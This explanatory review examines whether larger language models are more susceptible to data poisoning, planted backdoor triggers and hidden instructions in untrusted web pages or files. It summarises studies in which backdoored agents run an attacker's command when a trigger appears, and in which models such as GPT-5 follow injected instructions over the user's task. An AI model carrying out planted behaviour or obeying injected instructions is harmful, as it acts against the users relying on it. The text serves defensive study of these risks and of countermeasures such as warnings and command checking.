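There is good evidence that larger models are better at learning rare regularities. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks, and only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks. But learning more regularities can also help a model identify irrelevant cues, and Velmurugan's comparison of two Llama models suggests that it doesn't necessarily make each association stronger.

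Outsiders can use some regularities as cues. Boix-Adsera and Tessler reversed models' answers by combining irrelevant details, and some of their prompts also worked on other models. However, such cues matter most when a decision is close. Even strong associations made almost no difference in Abdullah X's tests with detailed applicant profiles.

Sun and colleagues found that alignment reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias, which fits the claim that post-training only hides associations. But post-training can also weaken them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning removed more than 85 per cent of a planted preference's effect from the two largest models, and about 60 per cent from the smallest.

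Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A capable model may be better at using cues and also better at ignoring the wrong ones. In Kukreja and colleagues' experiment, larger models were better at ignoring false statements. If a model's sensitivity to cues doubled while the share of irrelevant cues it acted on fell to a third of what it was, its overall exposure would fall by a third. Some larger models also seem harder to move with a steering vector.

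### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means putting harmful examples into a model's training data, often to create a backdoor. A backdoor is a planted association between a trigger and a behaviour, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Because researchers can control how many harmful examples a model sees, data poisoning is the best-measured case of a vulnerability that might grow with size.

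Early results conflicted. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models treat any text that mentioned a certain name as positive. A 3-billion-parameter model misclassified negative texts more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter one. But in another of the paper's experiments, meant to make models produce useless output, the largest model was the least susceptible. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) also found larger models harder to poison. One attack fully succeeded on LLaMA-7B when 3 per cent of the examples were poisoned, but it needed at least 5 per cent on LLaMA-13B and 10 per cent on LLaMA-30B.

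In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) made a much broader comparison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples of which at most 2 per cent were poisoned. They scored each model's harmful behaviour from 0 to 1, and on average the score rose more in larger models. If their regression uses natural logarithms, ten times as many parameters added about 0.15 to the score for answering harmful requests and 0.09 to the score for political bias. For a backdoor in code, the increase was about 0.06 and could have been due to chance (p = 0.129).

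Gemma 2 was the exception: its larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour. Bowen and colleagues note that this could be because the small version is unusually vulnerable, rather than because the larger ones are unusually robust. The score for harmful requests is also higher for more specific and convincing answers, so a larger model could score higher because it writes better answers, even if the training weakened its refusals no more than it weakened a smaller model's.

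Larger models are usually trained on more data, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether this protects larger models. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and tried to make them respond to a trigger with gibberish. One hundred poisoned documents failed, but 250 succeeded at every size, even though their share of the training tokens fell from 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model to 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

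Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger models train on more text and an attacker has more places to put the same number of poisoned documents. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the poisoned documents' smaller share of the training set. But that share mattered little in their own experiments, where the same number of poisoned documents had a similar effect when the two smaller models were trained on half or double the usual amount of text. The constant number of documents therefore doesn't show that a larger model is more susceptible to each one. Larger models may be more exposed mostly because their training sets are larger.

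The number of poisoned examples doesn't always determine how strong their effect is either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean data could strengthen a poison's effect. The effect weakened again only when poisoned examples became very rare.

The clearest increase with size comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three sizes of Qwen3 on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 per cent poisoned, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every task with the trigger present, and counted the tasks on which it produced the attacker's command at least once. This happened on 13.1 per cent of tasks at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. With a second kind of trigger, the rates were much lower but also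 rose with size (2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 per cent).

Counting any success in 32 attempts makes the rates look high. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the rate is 1 − (1 − p)³². The results for the first trigger imply average chances of at least 0.4, 2.3 and 7.9 per cent per attempt, which is still a large increase. All three models saw the same amounts of clean and poisoned text, so the amount of data can't explain the increase. But the largest of the three has only about seven times as many parameters as the smallest, and Hu and colleagues are extrapolating when they expect the trend to continue in the largest commercial models.

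Graf and colleagues found a different pattern after post-training. They poisoned models to favour one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model preferred the favoured company than an unpoisoned model of the same size did.

| Parameters | 0.1% poisoned, before fine-tuning | 0.1%, after | 0.001% poisoned, before fine-tuning | 0.001%, after |
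|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 150M | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260M | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709M | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

When 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned, model size made almost no difference to the effect before fine-tuning, and larger models kept less of the preference afterwards. When 0.001 per cent was poisoned, the effect before fine-tuning increased with model size. But Graf and colleagues gave each model training text in proportion to its size, so the largest was trained on 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest.

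The two studies' results on post-training may differ because one planted a response to a trigger and the other planted a general preference between companies. Clean examples that don't contain the trigger put little pressure on a model to change its response to it, while a general preference may be easier to disturb. Neither study tested this explanation.

Poison can also lower a model's general quality without planting any particular behaviour. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text containing random poison and measured the relative increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts clean text less well. It roughly followed

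increase = C·ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data. Both C and a were greater in larger models. A greater C means more damage, but a greater a makes the damage shrink faster as ε falls. Suppose C = 1 and a = 0.8 for a small model, and C = 2 and a = 1 for a large one. With 10 per cent poison, perplexity rises by 16 per cent in the small model and 20 per cent in the large one. With 1 per cent poison, the order reverses, at 2.5 and 2 per cent. (These constants are invented.) Which model is more fragile can therefore depend on how much poison there is.

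### Stronger associations or faster learning?

A larger model might be easier to poison because the planted behaviour fits associations it already has, or simply because it needs fewer examples to learn any pattern.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random strings of ones and zeros so that associations could not help. Larger models still memorised the strings after seeing them fewer times. When trained on an entirely new set of strings, the models learned it faster than the first, and the largest single-layer model memorised some strings after seeing them once.

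In tests on real text, larger models also tended to memorise more readily. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model needed about 32 exposures to memorise a passage, and an 8-billion-parameter model needed about 16. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that after six passes over a set of documents, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1 per cent of them, while two 70-billion-parameter Llama models had memorised 47 and 67 per cent. A 405-billion-parameter model learned more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models, probably because the training settings didn't suit it.

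Huang and colleagues offer an explanation. In a small model, updates for common tasks tend to overwrite what the model has just learned from a rare example. A larger model learns the common tasks so well that those updates become weak, and what it learned from the rare example lasts until the next one arrives. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens are also a rare pattern, so a larger model could retain what it learns from them in the same way.

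Faster learning is the simpler explanation for most of the poisoning results. Souly and colleagues' trigger, for example, has no obvious existing association with gibberish. But faster learning may not explain everything. Bowen and colleagues suggest that safety training might be easier to undo in larger models, and propose checking whether harmful behaviour shows a steeper trend with size than harmless behaviour does.

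That idea suggests a control in which researchers would teach each model a harmless pattern, such as ending its answer with the word "violet" whenever a made-up word appears in the question. They would count how many examples the model needs before it follows the pattern half the time, then repeat the count with the poisoned pattern in a fresh copy of the model. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible results.

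| Examples needed | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pattern | 400 | 100 |
| Poisoned pattern, if only learning speed differs | 800 | 200 |
| Poisoned pattern, if the larger model has an extra weakness | 800 | 100 |

If the two models differ only in learning speed, the poisoned pattern takes twice as many examples as the harmless one at both sizes. If the larger model also has an extra weakness to poisoning, that ratio falls from 2 in the smaller model to 1 in the larger one. To test whether associations cause the extra weakness, researchers could compare two harmless patterns of equal length, one linking words the model already associates and one linking unrelated words. If associations matter, the advantage of the pattern with associated words should grow with model size.

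Comparisons between model sizes need care with training settings. *TRAP* (2026) describes a comparison in which a 1-billion-parameter model seemed to memorise less than a 70-million-parameter one, but only because its learning rate was ten times lower. It also compares runs with different learning rates at the point where they fit the training data equally well, and matching models by fit in this way would help here.

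Even if learning speed explains the whole trend, the weakness would still grow with capability, since learning from few examples is part of what makes larger models useful. In that case, though, developers would gain more from checking their training data than from trying to weaken associations.

### Hidden instructions in untrusted text

An AI agent may read a web page or file that contains an instruction its user never wrote. The instruction states the desired behaviour openly, so following it isn't implicit steering. These cases are still a good test of whether more capable models are more vulnerable, since such models are generally better at following instructions.

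*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long computer tasks and found that hidden instructions influenced their actions in 19.6 per cent of runs on average. Across the 16 models it plotted, the correlation between how often a model was influenced and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. More capable models tended to be influenced slightly less often, but with so few models, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.25. Within model families, size had no consistent effect on how often models were influenced.

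| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 29.9% (3B) | 22.0% (8B) |
| Gemma 3 | 18.7% (12B) | 13.8% (27B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 20.9% (14B) | 25.7% (32B) |

Competence can make a model more vulnerable to hidden instructions, as GPT-5 shows. It followed them in 26.3 per cent of runs, often treating them as a necessary part of the job, and still finished the user's task 94.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller version, followed them in only 8.4 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the study, 3.2 per cent, but this isn't evidence of resistance, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

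Other comparisons disagree on whether more capable models are more vulnerable. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), the most capable of three Llama models followed hidden instructions most often on every benchmark. Two of the three had 70 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the order. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a large public competition, more capable Claude 4.5 models followed hidden instructions less often, with rates of 1.3 per cent for Haiku, 1.0 for Sonnet and 0.5 for Opus. The paper concludes that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. *BASIS* (2026) adds that the effect of size depends on the prompt's layout, and that larger models may still follow hidden instructions when the layout offers little protection.

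Capability seems to help somewhat more with ordinary disturbances. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), the three most capable of ten models lost, on average, less than half as much performance as the others. But on one benchmark, a DeepSeek model lost more than ten times as much as another DeepSeek model with an almost equal capability score.

### Steerability as a safeguard

Developers can use the same responsiveness that attackers exploit. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues tested a plain warning not to follow instructions in the material on a subset of especially effective attacks. The warning reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent. The largest drop, 68.6 percentage points, was in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the highest attack success rate of all 19 models in the main test. A model that is easy to steer towards an attacker's goal may also be easy to steer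 away from it, although a model with a higher attack success rate also has more room to improve.

The warning also raised Gemini's task completion under attack by 42.4 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9 points. Training can help too. In *Meta-SecAlign*, fine-tuning against hidden instructions made all three Llama models follow them less often. Fast learning could reduce the amount of such training that larger models need, much as it may make them easier to poison.

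### Practical consequences

Developers should test each model size separately rather than rely on results for a smaller model, because the exceptions in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 show that a trend in one family can reverse in another. They should also retest when the surrounding software changes. When Nguyen, Guo and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks on the same models in different agent software, only 102 succeeded again.

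Asking the question in several wordings and averaging the log-odds helps with close decisions. If rewording shifts the log-odds at random with a standard deviation of 2, averaging 16 independent versions reduces the standard deviation to 0.5. With a closed model that doesn't reveal probabilities, developers can count answers instead. Averaging won't cancel a cue that survives every rewording, such as an irrelevant list of animals, so removing material the model doesn't need also helps. Paraphrasing isn't a dependable defence against hidden instructions either. Rewriting the text before the agent read it cut the attacks' success rate by only 16.3 points on the hard subset, and raised it for two of the five models.

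A model that passes explicit tests may still have the weakness. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for a clean model. The poisoned models also never produced the attacker's command on a separate set of ordinary tasks. Tests with indirect cues can reveal some problems that direct questions miss, but no test can include every trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, which can stop a harmful action even if nobody has found the trigger.
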